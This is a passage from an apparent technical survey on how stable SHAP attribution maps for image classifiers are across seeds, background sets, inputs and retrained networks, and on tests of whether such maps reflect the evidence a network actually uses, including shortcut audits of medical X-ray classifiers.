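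How to interpret a difference between SHAP maps depends on whether the random seed, the background set, the image or the network changed between runs. The studies of seeds and background sets below use tabular data, such as loan or patient records, so their results apply only partly to photographs.

### Measuring the difference between two maps

Suppose two runs give credits to the same $n$ regions. The Euclidean distance between the maps is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in credit. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the regions. If region $i$ moves $d_i$ places between the two rankings, the correlation is

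$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation between two maps equals 1 if they rank the regions in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and is close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked regions that the two maps have in common. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of regions on both top-$k$ lists by the number on at least one of them. If two top-three lists share two regions, the overlap is 2/3 and the Jaccard index is 2/4.

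The same change can look large on one of these measures and small on another. For example, a map of 50 superpixels might have four regions with credits of 3, 2, 1.01 and 1.00, and 46 with credits between 0 and 0.01. The table shows five ways a second map might differ from this one. Regions rank by the absolute value of their credit.

| Change in the second map | Distance | Rank correlation | Jaccard index, top 3 |
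| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third and fourth regions swap credits | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Strongest region swaps credits with the tenth | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| The 46 faint regions swap credits at random | under 0.07 | about 0.22 | 1 |
| Every credit doubles | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Strongest credit goes from 3 to −3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Jaccard index drops by half when two nearly tied regions swap ranks, even though their colours look the same. Rank correlation stays at 0.99 when the strongest region falls to tenth place, but drops to 0.22 when only the faint regions change. Neither measure changes when the strongest region turns from red to blue. The distance does, but it is also large when all the credits double and the pattern stays the same.

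The number of regions affects what counts as good agreement. Two unrelated top-three lists have an average Jaccard index of 0.26 if they come from 8 features, but only 0.04 if they come from 50 superpixels. An average index of 0.3 would therefore be little better than chance with 8 features but far better with 50 superpixels.

### A new random seed

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues tested how much Kernel SHAP varies from run to run in *Shaping Up SHAP* (2024). They used eight tables with 12 to 57 features, picked ten records from each, and explained every record 20 times. Each explanation listed four features. They calculated a Jaccard index for all 20 runs together by dividing the number of features that appeared in all 20 lists by the number that appeared in at least one.

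This version of the index is strict. If 19 runs agree and the last one replaces a single feature, the index is 0.6, while the average over all pairs of runs is 0.96. More runs can lower the index but never raise it. Kelodjou and colleagues report an index of 0.74 for a record from a dry bean dataset, with a budget of 200. Their formula cannot produce 0.74 from lists of four features, because any disagreement lowers the index to 0.6 or less. The figure is presumably some kind of average, and it should not be compared with pairwise figures from other studies.

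They trace the instability to the way Kernel SHAP picks coalitions. Layer 1 contains all coalitions that show or hide exactly one feature, layer 2 those that show or hide exactly two, and so on. Kernel SHAP includes whole layers as long as their weight is large enough, then draws at random from the rest. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, it takes the 30 coalitions of layer 1 and the 210 of layer 2, then draws the remaining 960 from layers 3 to 7. Their variant, ST-SHAP, also takes all 910 coalitions of layer 3, so it draws only the last 50 at random, all from layer 4. When the budget exactly covers whole layers, ST-SHAP draws nothing at random and every run gives the same credits. Its Jaccard index was 1 at those budgets, and at budgets in between it was generally more stable than Kernel SHAP.

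The same method would work for photographs, but the layers are large. With 50 superpixels, layer 1 has 100 coalitions and layer 2 has another 2,450. A budget of 100 coalitions would therefore give the same map every time, but that map would be based only on images that are nearly blank or nearly complete.

Such a map can be wrong on every run. Suppose a face detector gives a score of 1 if the eyes are visible with at least one of the nose, mouth and ears. It also gives 1 if the nose, mouth and ears are all visible without the eyes, and 0 in every other case. Any region alone scores 0, and hiding any single region leaves the score at 1. Layer 1 therefore doesn't distinguish the regions, and each gets ¼. The exact Shapley values are ½ for the eyes and 1/6 for each of the others.

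Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 credits with exact Shapley values on five of their tables. The rankings were usually similar. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged between 0.64 and 1. The sizes of the credits agreed less reliably, as measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a method that gives every feature the same credit. $R^2$ averaged 0.98 or more for all three models of Boston house prices, but 0.02 for a random forest on credit-card data and −0.07 for another type of model on the bean data. Their main quality check would miss such errors because it compares the fitted formula with the model's scores on the same coalitions used for the fit.

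For image networks, the accuracy test in ViT Shapley can be used to estimate indirectly how much SHAP maps change with the random seed. On photographs divided into 196 patches, standard Kernel SHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to reach a correlation of almost 0.8 with near-exact values. If the errors of two such runs are independent, the runs' correlation with each other is about $0.8^2=0.64$. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of evaluations, this correlation would be only about 0.23 with 20,000 evaluations, or 0.47 with the same number and paired sampling. These extrapolations suggest that two maps with this many patches can look quite different even with many more evaluations than most users choose.

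Dividing the image into fewer regions can remove the variation between runs, but it makes the map less detailed. Ten superpixels form only 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so a budget of 1,022 evaluations covers them all, and the map is exact whatever the random seed.

### A new background set

Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for training the model and explaining it, so that they can vary each alone. The explanation seed controls both the choice of background records and the sampling of coalitions, but on two of their three tabular datasets the background probably causes nearly all the variation. Those datasets have eight features, which form only 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and Kernel SHAP's default limit of more than 2,000 samples is enough to evaluate them all.

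Hwang and colleagues call the differing explanations of a prediction "internally valid". This is fair if the explanations use different background sets, but too generous if they differ because of coalition sampling, since at most one of two different estimates of the same game can be exact.

The tables held census data on the incomes of 45,960 people, 988 German credit records and 392 records from a diabetes study. Hwang and colleagues trained six kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks, and used background sets of 100 records, or 50 for the diabetes data. On the income data, a new explanation seed changed the results more than retraining the model did, but on the two smaller tables retraining changed them more. Hwang and colleagues attribute the income result partly to the difficulty of summarising high-dimensional data with 100 records, but the income table has only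 half as many features as the credit table. They also give a simpler explanation, that a large training set makes retrained models more alike.

The explanations looked fairly steady by Euclidean distance and unsteady by the Jaccard index of the top three features. Rank-biased overlap gave results in between. It averages the overlap of the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, with weights that are multiplied by $p$ at each step, where $p$ is less than 1. With eight features and $p=7/8$, the value Hwang and colleagues chose, swapping the first two features lowers the score by 0.125 and swapping the last two lowers it by 0.008.

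They also report that the Jaccard results often came close to a randomised baseline, but the rankings in that baseline already tend to resemble each other. Both are drawn around a common order, and a ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor $q$ for each pair of features it puts out of that order. At $q=0.4$, two rankings of eight features share the same top feature 43 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for unrelated rankings. Hwang and colleagues used values of $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 because about 0.4 matched the variation they had observed, so their choice of $q$ partly explains why the results were close to the baseline.

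The credits of individual features show how serious the disagreement is. In the German credit data, one feature leads and the next ones are nearly tied, so tiny changes reorder them, and much of the low Jaccard index comes from differences that hardly matter. In the income data, the leading features themselves vary a lot, so a user who acted on the top three could be misled.

SHAP explanations can change when they are computed again, even if the model's prediction is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, with uncertain ones between 0.4 and 0.6. The SHAP values for confident predictions changed less in absolute terms, but they were also smaller, so the top three features still changed often.

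A larger background set reduces this variation. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested sizes from 100 to 1,000 on hospital records from 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They used the SHAP software's version of Deep SHAP to explain a small neural network's predictions of whether each patient would die. For each size, they drew 100 background sets at random. Going from 100 to 1,000 records cut the variance of the credits, added up over all 21 variables, by a factor of about 13, compared with the factor of 10 that the square-root law predicts. But they dropped the signs of the credits before calculating the variance, so a variable that switched between 0.1 and −0.1 would count as perfectly stable.

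They also ranked the variables by their total credit over 13,476 patients, split each ranking into quarters, and compared the rankings in pairs. The Jaccard index measures whether the same variables fall into the same quarter of both rankings. An order score, which they adapted from a test of machine translation, measures whether the same variables stand next to each other in the same order.

| Part of the ranking | Jaccard, 100 records | Jaccard, 1,000 records | Order score, 100 records | Order score, 1,000 records |
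| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top quarter | 0.903 | 0.936 | 0.478 | 0.657 |
| Second quarter | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.269 | 0.476 |
| Third quarter | 0.832 | 0.911 | 0.360 | 0.624 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.950 | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.818 |

Middle-ranked variables moved most at every size. This is partly because of the method, since a variable in a middle quarter can move up or down into another quarter, while one in the top or bottom quarter can move in only one direction. The rankings also average over thousands of patients, so a ranking for one patient may well be less stable.

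For photographs, the background set matters only for methods that use one, such as marginal sampling, Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP. The square-root law should also apply to these methods, because they average over a random sample of background images. How much the maps change depends on how much the background images differ in their effect on the score.

The dog game illustrates how much the grass's credit can vary with the choice of background images. Suppose half of all training images have grass where the photograph does, and the rest of their content has no effect on the dog logit. If the software hides the grass using a background image that also has grass there, the credit is 0. If the background image has no grass there, the credit is 7/6. The average over all the training images is 0.58. The credit computed with a random set of 100 images typically differs from this average by 0.06,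 and with a set of 10 by 0.18.

### A slightly different image

Two nearly identical photographs can also get different maps. The usual measure is max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey define as the largest distance between the map of an image and the map of any other image within radius $r$ of the first.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a limit on this change. Suppose the class score never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance between images, and noise turns the photograph $x$ into $x'$. Hidden regions get the same replacement pixels in both cases, so the score of each masked image changes by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two scores, so it changes by at most twice as much. For $d$ regions together, this gives

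$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The argument works when the hidden regions are filled with a fixed colour or by marginal sampling. With blurring or inpainting, the replacement pixels depend on the photograph, so noise in the photograph can change them too. For conditional sampling, Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L+2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible score and $M$ measures how quickly the likely contents of the hidden regions change with the visible pixels. Conditional maps can therefore be more sensitive to noise in the image.

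This worst-case limit is loose. For 196 patches, $2\sqrt d$ is 28, so if noise can shift the class score by at most 0.1, the limit allows the map to move by a distance of up to 2.8. The limit is the same for occlusion, so it gives no reason to expect steadier maps from Shapley values. Lin and colleagues also give a limit based on the sum of squared changes over all coalitions, which is lower for Shapley values. For 16 patches, its factor is 0.35 for Shapley values and 4.1 for occlusion. Occlusion uses only 17 scores here, so a change in one of them affects it more than it affects Shapley values, which average over all coalitions.

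They tested the link to $L$ mostly on images. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. They added random noise to 100 test images per dataset and recomputed the maps, using square patches as players and a fixed replacement. More weight decay made the Shapley maps change less on all three datasets, but on Imagenette, strong weight decay could also make the classifier less accurate.

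Distance alone is weak evidence, because a network with smaller scores has smaller credits, which therefore change less. Lin and colleagues found the same trend with rank correlation on MNIST and on a table of wine data, which suggests that the order of the regions also became steadier. Estimation error may also have added to the measured changes. Lin and colleagues used 20,000 random coalitions for the 196 patches of an Imagenette photograph, and by the estimate above, two maps at that budget could differ considerably even without noise in the image.

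The bound also implies, according to Lin and colleagues, that the robustness of an attribution "in some sense reduces to model robustness". An unstable map may therefore correctly describe an unstable network. Suppose invisible noise raises the dog logit of the grass alone from 1 to 3 and leaves every other score in the dog game unchanged. The full photograph still scores 6, but the exact credits of head, body and grass change from 3.17, 1.67 and 1.17 to 2.83, 1.33 and 1.83. The grass overtakes the body because the network now responds more strongly to the grass. A method that gave the same map before and after the noise would hide this change.

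Low max-sensitivity does not by itself make an explanation good, since a program that gave every region of every photograph a credit of 1 would have a max-sensitivity of zero. Running the network on the original photograph and its slightly altered copy, with the same regions masked in each, can show whether the explanation or the network is unstable. If the network's scores barely differ but the maps do, the cause is estimation error.

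### A retrained network

Much the same proof applies to two networks $f$ and $f'$ explained on the same photograph. For Shapley values, Lin and colleagues show that the distance between the maps is at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference between the networks' scores. When masked pixels are filled with a fixed colour or by marginal sampling, this largest difference is taken over all possible inputs, including masked images unlike any photograph. Two networks can therefore give the same predictions on every test image and still have very different maps.

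Lin and colleagues show this with artificial tabular data in which the first two features are always equal. One model uses coefficients of 5, 0, 3 and 1 for its four features, and the other uses 0, 5, 3 and 1, so the models make identical predictions on all realistic data. Their Shapley values were nearly the same with conditional sampling but could differ greatly with a fixed replacement or marginal sampling. The marginal maps of two dog classifiers should likewise differ greatly if each classifier uses a different one of the two red corner markers.

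Some changes to a network should change the map completely. Adebayo and colleagues test this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. If the map still looks the same afterwards, it cannot depend on what the network learned. When Lin and colleagues ran this test on the wine data, explanations from Shapley values and other methods that remove features diverged from the originals faster than those from integrated gradients.

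Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, studied the more ordinary case of retraining the same architecture. Their networks included DenseNet121, a deep image classifier, trained on chest X-rays, and smaller networks trained on MNIST. They changed settings that have nothing to do with the task: the random seed, the order of the training images and the dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each pair of networks, they fitted a simple classifier to predict which network a SHAP map came from. The accuracy of this classifier measures how separable the two sets of maps are.

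All the architectures showed high separability, which is direct evidence from images that the retrained networks' maps differed systematically. The result is hard to dismiss as sampling noise, because random errors do not depend on the network and would not help the classifier tell the networks apart unless each network had its own background set. But separability does not measure how large the differences are. If every map from one network had slightly higher credit in the same corner pixel, the classifier could be right every time while a radiologist saw no difference. The measure can also miss large differences. If two networks' maps disagreed strongly on every X-ray but in no consistent direction, the classifier would do no better than chance.

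Watson and colleagues also compared neural networks with support vector machines, which reach nearly the same solution in training whatever the seed. They conclude that the inconsistency comes from deep learning and not necessarily from the explanation methods. In one of their networks, the final layer became similar across training runs while a middle layer did not. They take this as a sign that networks with similar outputs and accuracy can differ internally, though internal differences alone cannot change an exact SHAP map.

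The chest X-ray result limits what one can learn about a disease from a single network. If a retrained network with the same accuracy gives most of the credit to another part of the lung, the original map shows which areas the first network used but may reveal little about the disease. Averaging the logits of several retrained networks can help, because it also averages their exact maps and so shrinks credit that is specific to one training run. A hospital that uses only one of the networks still needs that network's own map.

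### What a report must state

A reader who sees a single map has no way of knowing how much it would change on another run. The checklist of Sarpong and Commey has ten items, numbered R1 to R10, for any study that uses methods of this kind. They offer it as a proposal, not as an agreed standard. Four of the items bear most directly on the sources of change above, but each leaves a gap:

| Source of change | What the checklist asks for | What would make the instability visible |
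| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | R7: number of samples, seeds, and variance estimates and convergence checks where feasible | Maps from several seeds with everything else fixed |
| Background set | R3: where the reference images come from and how many there are | Maps from several random sets of the same size |
| Input image | R9: at least one measure of stability, such as max-sensitivity | The change in the network's scores on the same masked images |
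| Network | R1: the architecture and training data | Maps from retrained networks, if the claim is about the data |

Stating the seed makes a map reproducible but not stable, because anyone who uses the same seed gets the same errors. Readers also need to know how large the credits are to judge a stability measure, such as the max-sensitivity of 0.18 within a radius of 0.02 in the checklist's sample report for an image classifier. Display choices can also hide change, since smoothing and clipping can make two different maps look alike. Item R2 covers whether the map shows signed or absolute credits and whether the software smoothed, clipped or rescaled them for display.

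Before anyone claims that two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey also recommend checking that both explain the same class score and use the same regions. The next steps are to compare the value functions and reference images, and to measure each method's estimation error against a run with a larger budget. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these steps.

Repeated runs need not waste computing time, because with permutation sampling the average of ten maps from different seeds is the same as one map with ten times as many orders. A user can publish the average and use the ten separate maps to show the spread. Each common measure misses some kinds of change, so a user should report at least the typical spread of each region's credit and the overlap of the top regions.

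For the dog photograph, a report might state that the map divides the dog logit among 50 superpixels, with hidden regions filled from 100 training images. It might also state that the average top-five Jaccard index was 0.9 across ten seeds with the same background set, but 0.5 across ten background sets with the same seed. A reader would know from these invented figures that enlarging the background set would steady the map more than sampling more coalitions.

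## Whether SHAP maps find the evidence a network uses

A SHAP map can be the same on every run and still highlight pixels that had little effect on the prediction. The most common checks for this need only the network and the map, and they provide the weakest evidence. Researchers get stronger evidence by using images made so that the network has only one cue to learn, or by changing the suspected cue in a real image and seeing whether the prediction changes.

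### Insertion and deletion scores

Developers of new methods still present insertion and deletion scores as evidence of faithfulness. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) does so for masks that a network learns to place on its own input.

Both scores come from running the network on partly covered photographs, and SHAP computes its credits from the same kind of images. A good score therefore mainly shows that the map summarises how the network responds to covered images. When Jain and colleagues covered parts of a flatworm photograph, their network labelled it a crossword puzzle. Errors like this affect both the map and its score, so the score cannot be used to detect them.

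The scores also favour maps that use the same replacement rule as the test. Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and the network's score is $2a+b$. The brightness of $a$ is 0.6 and that of $b$ is 0.9, so the score is 2.1. If SHAP replaces hidden pixels with black (0), $a$ gets 1.2 and $b$ gets 0.9. If it uses mid-grey (0.5), $a$ gets 0.2 and $b$ gets 0.4. Both maps are exact, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders, and each gets the better (lower) deletion score when the test uses its own colour:

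| Map | Deletion score, black | Deletion score, grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP with black, which ranks $a$ first | 0.975 | 1.85 |
| SHAP with grey, which ranks $b$ first | 1.125 | 1.75 |

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in deep networks. They applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, and repeated it with different replacement rules. The study's 11 rules add noise, insert a single value such as zero or the mean, average or shuffle pixels locally, or keep only part of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the rule, so a developer could pick a rule under which a favoured method ranks first. The deletion test was just as unreliable on a vision transformer.

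Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on the ResNet50, but it did so by relying on images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly covered image was by comparing the network's internal response to it with the closest response to a training image. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, because the test starts from a fully covered picture. Most of the deletion score came from images much closer to the training data. Insertion therefore mostly measures how quickly a method gets the network back to familiar images. This may suit SHAP, which gives nearly blank images as much weight as nearly complete ones, but it reveals little about how the network treats the complete photograph.

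Picard and colleagues also show that the problem exists for a simple network whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$. If the test replaces removed pixels with zero, the best order of removal follows $w_ix_i$, which is how occlusion and integrated gradients rank the pixels. SHAP is not among the six methods in the proof, but with the same zero replacement it assigns $w_ix_i$ to pixel $i$ and would tie with them for the best result.

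If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed pixel, the scores along the deletion curve have an expected sum of

$$d\,f(x)+\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d-j+1)\,w_{u_j},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $u_j$ is the $j$-th one removed. The best order now depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the largest weight should come first, but this is a sign error. The first pixel has the largest factor, so the sum is lowest when the smallest weight comes first. Their main conclusion survives the correction, because the two rules still call for different rankings.

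They found that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as other researchers had proposed, left the ranking just as dependent on the replacement rule. Inpainting can give a correct map a poor score. If a network tells wolves from huskies only by the snow, a correct map ranks the snow first, but the inpainting algorithm replaces it with more snow, which leaves the evidence in place. Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that makes the network's second-to-last layer output zeros. Replacing pixels with this image removed information with less distortion than the usual rules, but each network needs its own image, and the search is not guaranteed to find the best one.

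Another test erases the top-ranked pixels from all the training images, trains a new network on what is left, and checks whether its accuracy falls. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that this test fails when different features can support the same accuracy. Suppose every dog photograph has a red marker in each top corner and the original network uses only the left one. A new network trained without the left markers can use the right ones and be just as accurate, so the test would wrongly reject a map that correctly highlights the left marker.

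### Overlap with the object's outline

If a network recognises dogs by the lawn, a faithful map should highlight the lawn and fail a test of overlap with the dog's outline. A program that traced the dog in every photograph without using the network would get a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human judgement as evidence that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful. The concern is realistic because regions that people had marked as spurious in Salient ImageNet changed the class scores in tests by Nagarajan and colleagues.

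An overlap test would be fair if we knew that the network used the object, but this is hard to know even for specially built images. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these images could be accurate using the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so nobody could say which a correct map should highlight. The benchmark's designers had assumed that an accurate network must be using the background.

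*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) uses a less demanding test. It compares pairs of networks and pairs of images in which a feature should matter more in one than in the other. Some methods were more likely than others to credit a feature wrongly. Zhou and colleagues object that this benchmark also requires methods to credit objects that the network may not need, because it can get the right answer from the background alone.

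### Crosses, malaria cells and green lights

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) compares several SHAP explainers on tasks where a known object decides the label. It also introduces h-Shap, a method for networks that label an image positive if it contains at least one such object.

h-Shap cuts the picture into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 evaluations. It drops every quadrant whose credit is not above a threshold and cuts the others into four again. It then repeats the calculation inside each of these, with the rest of the picture hidden, until the squares reach a chosen minimum size. The squares that remain share the credit equally. In a picture with a 32-by-32 grid and one relevant square, this takes at most five levels of 16 evaluations, or 80 in total, whereas the Shapley formula would need $2^{1024}$.

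The equal split is exact if any relevant pixel alone raises the score from 0 to 1. With $k$ such pixels, symmetry gives each $1/k$, and all other pixels get zero. h-Shap fails when a network needs two parts that lie in different quadrants. Both quadrants get credit at first, but the network's score is zero when either is hidden, so h-Shap finds nothing inside them. Teneggi and colleagues note that objects can fall between quadrants and suggest averaging over shifted grids. Their maps of infected cells also failed when the smallest squares were 5 by 5 pixels, too small to show a recognisable part of a cell.

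They used three tasks:

| What makes an image positive | Image size in pixels | Network's accuracy | Images explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one cross among other shapes | 100 × 120 | over 99% | 600 |
| At least one blood cell with a malaria parasite at the trophozoite stage | 1,200 × 1,600 | over 99% | 112 |
| A green traffic light | 960 × 1,280 | about 95% | 300 |

Teneggi and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision $P$ is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the object, and recall $R$ is the share of the object's pixels that the map highlights. On all three tasks, h-Shap had higher F1 scores than Gradient SHAP, Deep SHAP and Partition SHAP, and it was 10 to 100 times faster. GradCAM was faster than h-Shap but less accurate. The individual scores and run times are plotted but not listed. On the two tasks with large images, the maps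 of Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP looked empty because they highlighted single pixels too small to see.

The F1 comparison is harsher on the other SHAP explainers than it seems, because Teneggi and colleagues counted a pixel as highlighted if its credit was above one millionth. A map that put 99 percent of its credit on the cross but left a trace on every other pixel would count as highlighting the whole picture. A cross fills at most 100 of the 12,000 pixels, so the map's F1 score would be below 0.02. With six crosses, the score could reach almost 0.1. This may partly explain why the other methods did worse on images with one cross than on images with six. h-Shap avoids the problem by setting everything below its threshold to zero.

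Only the first task comes close to fixing in advance what evidence the network must use, because the crosses alone determine the label. In an example from this task, h-Shap's top pixels lay mostly on the crosses, while the other methods also highlighted other shapes. In the other two tasks, the correct answer is again the object's location. But the network could recognise a green light partly from moving traffic and still reach its 95 percent accuracy.

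### A cue the network has to use

Zhou and colleagues solved this problem by collecting photographs of similar bird species and assigning the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could predict them. They then altered only the images with the positive label, using a blur, a brightness change, a hue shift, pixel noise or a watermark. A network that predicts the new labels well has to use the alteration.

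Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70 percent of them had test accuracy above 95 percent. In a map of such a network, nearly all the credit should lie in the region the alteration can affect. They measured the share of credit in that region as the sum of the absolute credits inside it divided by the sum over the whole image.

SHAP did best of the five methods, ahead of LIME, GradCAM and two gradient methods. On average, it put 69 percent of its credit in a region covering 40 percent of the image. A random map would put 40 percent there, so SHAP closed only about half the gap between chance and a perfect result.

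The missing 31 percent could come from estimation error rather than from the definition of Shapley values. Suppose an image has ten regions, and the exact credits are 1 for each of the four altered regions and 0 for the other six. If estimation error moves each of the six by 0.3 in either direction, their absolute credits add up to 1.8, and the share inside the altered area falls to $4/5.8$, or 69 percent. Masking may also contribute. A network that has learned to detect blur may respond to the sharp edges of a grey patch anywhere in the image, and even exact Shapley values would then credit regions outside the altered area.

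The result also depended on the type of alteration. The share of SHAP credit given to watermarks rose steadily as the network became more accurate in training, as it should, but for other alterations the trend was weak or noisy. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks in a larger font, which is a drawback because users can find those without help. The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had led to a negative prediction.

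In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$, so that the bird was also informative. To work out how much credit the alteration should get, they treated it and the rest of the image as two players and used test accuracy as the value function. A perfect network has an accuracy of 1 with the alteration, ½ with neither player and at most $r$ with the rest alone. The alteration's Shapley value is therefore at least

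$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-r)\bigr]=\tfrac12(1.5-r).$$

The total to be shared is ½, so the alteration should get a share of at least $1.5-r$, or 70 percent at $r=0.8$. As $r$ rose, the share SHAP gave the alteration fell as expected for watermarks, but not for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find it worrying that maps conflict with the Shapley axioms in this way. But their calculation divides the accuracy over a whole dataset, while a SHAP map divides the class score of one image, so an exact map could fall outside their range without violating any axiom.

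They recommend that, before any real audit, auditors train a network that must use a known feature and check whether the chosen method highlights it. This trial also tests the regions, replacement rule and budget that the auditors plan to use.

### Networks with random weights

The randomised-weight test, which Lin and colleagues ran on the wine data, comes from Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It can randomise the weights all at once, layer by layer, or in one layer only. A companion test compares the original network with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that some popular methods, including Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, turned out not to depend on what the network had learned.

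Later tests included several SHAP variants. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 paper, found that the maps of DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of Deep SHAP, changed when the weights were randomised. When Teneggi and colleagues randomised all the weights of their cross detector, the maps of Gradient SHAP, Deep SHAP, Partition SHAP and h-Shap all degraded, as they should.

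This test is easy to pass. A program that ignored the network and coloured the regions at random would pass it, because its maps from before and after the weights were randomized would be unrelated. Exact SHAP credits must add up to the network's class score minus its base value, so they can hardly stay the same when random weights change both.

Failing the test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images and the task. If a picture shows one object on a plain background, a map may highlight that object for both the trained and the random network. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network, even though Guided Backprop had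 failed the original test.

### An audit of COVID-19 X-rays

In a real audit, nobody has planted a cue, so auditors have to confirm what a map suggests by other means. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) for networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were very accurate on X-rays from the same sources as their training data and much less accurate on X-rays from elsewhere, which already suggested that they relied on a shortcut.

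The researchers used Gradient SHAP to look for the evidence the network relied on. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the image edges and the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different collections, so details like these could reveal an image's source and therefore its likely label.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked the maps in two other ways. They trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and the changes included the markers and borders. They also edited X-rays directly, for example by swapping the markers between images, and the classifier's output changed, which showed that the network responded to features the maps had highlighted. The audit is good evidence that a SHAP map can help expose a shortcut, but it cannot show how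 often such maps miss one.

A more recent auditing method also follows up its maps with interventions. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare the network under audit with two others. One predicts the same label but learned from data balanced by a sensitive attribute, such as a demographic group. The other predicts the attribute itself. For each image, they divide the attribution maps of all three networks into a grid and rank the cells. They then remove whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain from the other two rankings, and correlate what is left:

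$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}}=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w}\bigr),$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the rankings of the audited, attribute and balanced networks, and $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ that $w$ does not explain. A high value suggests that the audited network looks where the attribute network looks. The contribution of each cell to the correlation gives a map of possible shortcut regions, and an algorithm groups images with similar patterns.

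Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin images and tissue samples. Some groups contained a large share of the network's errors, so an auditor could inspect those first. Masking the regions the method linked to the real task made the classifier much worse, which supports the task maps. Weakening the shortcut regions while strengthening the task regions generally reduced differences in accuracy between subgroups. The shortcut maps need cautious interpretation because a cell also counts as a shortcut region if both networks rank it lower than expected. The auditor must also name the sensitive attribute in advance, so this method would not find a shortcut that nobody suspected.

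### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, to assess knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds. In each training set, they gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

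To find out whether a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to another class. They counted the network as relying on the cue if its prediction switched to the cue's class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time for every cue. This test establishes the shortcut without any map, but only because the researchers knew which cue to add.

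They tested four attribution methods, none of them SHAP. The closest is integrated gradients, which is Gradient SHAP with a single reference image. For images with a tag, they compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. The measure was structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures:

| Task | Plain gradient, network relies on tag | Plain gradient, normal network | Integrated gradients, network relies on tag | Integrated gradients, normal network |
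| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On the dog photographs, the maps resembled the ideal tag map about as much when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it. A user who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relied on it. The similarity measure probably exaggerates this problem, because two mostly blank maps are structurally similar even if their few bright spots differ. The maps did even worse on the blurred background, where none of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut.

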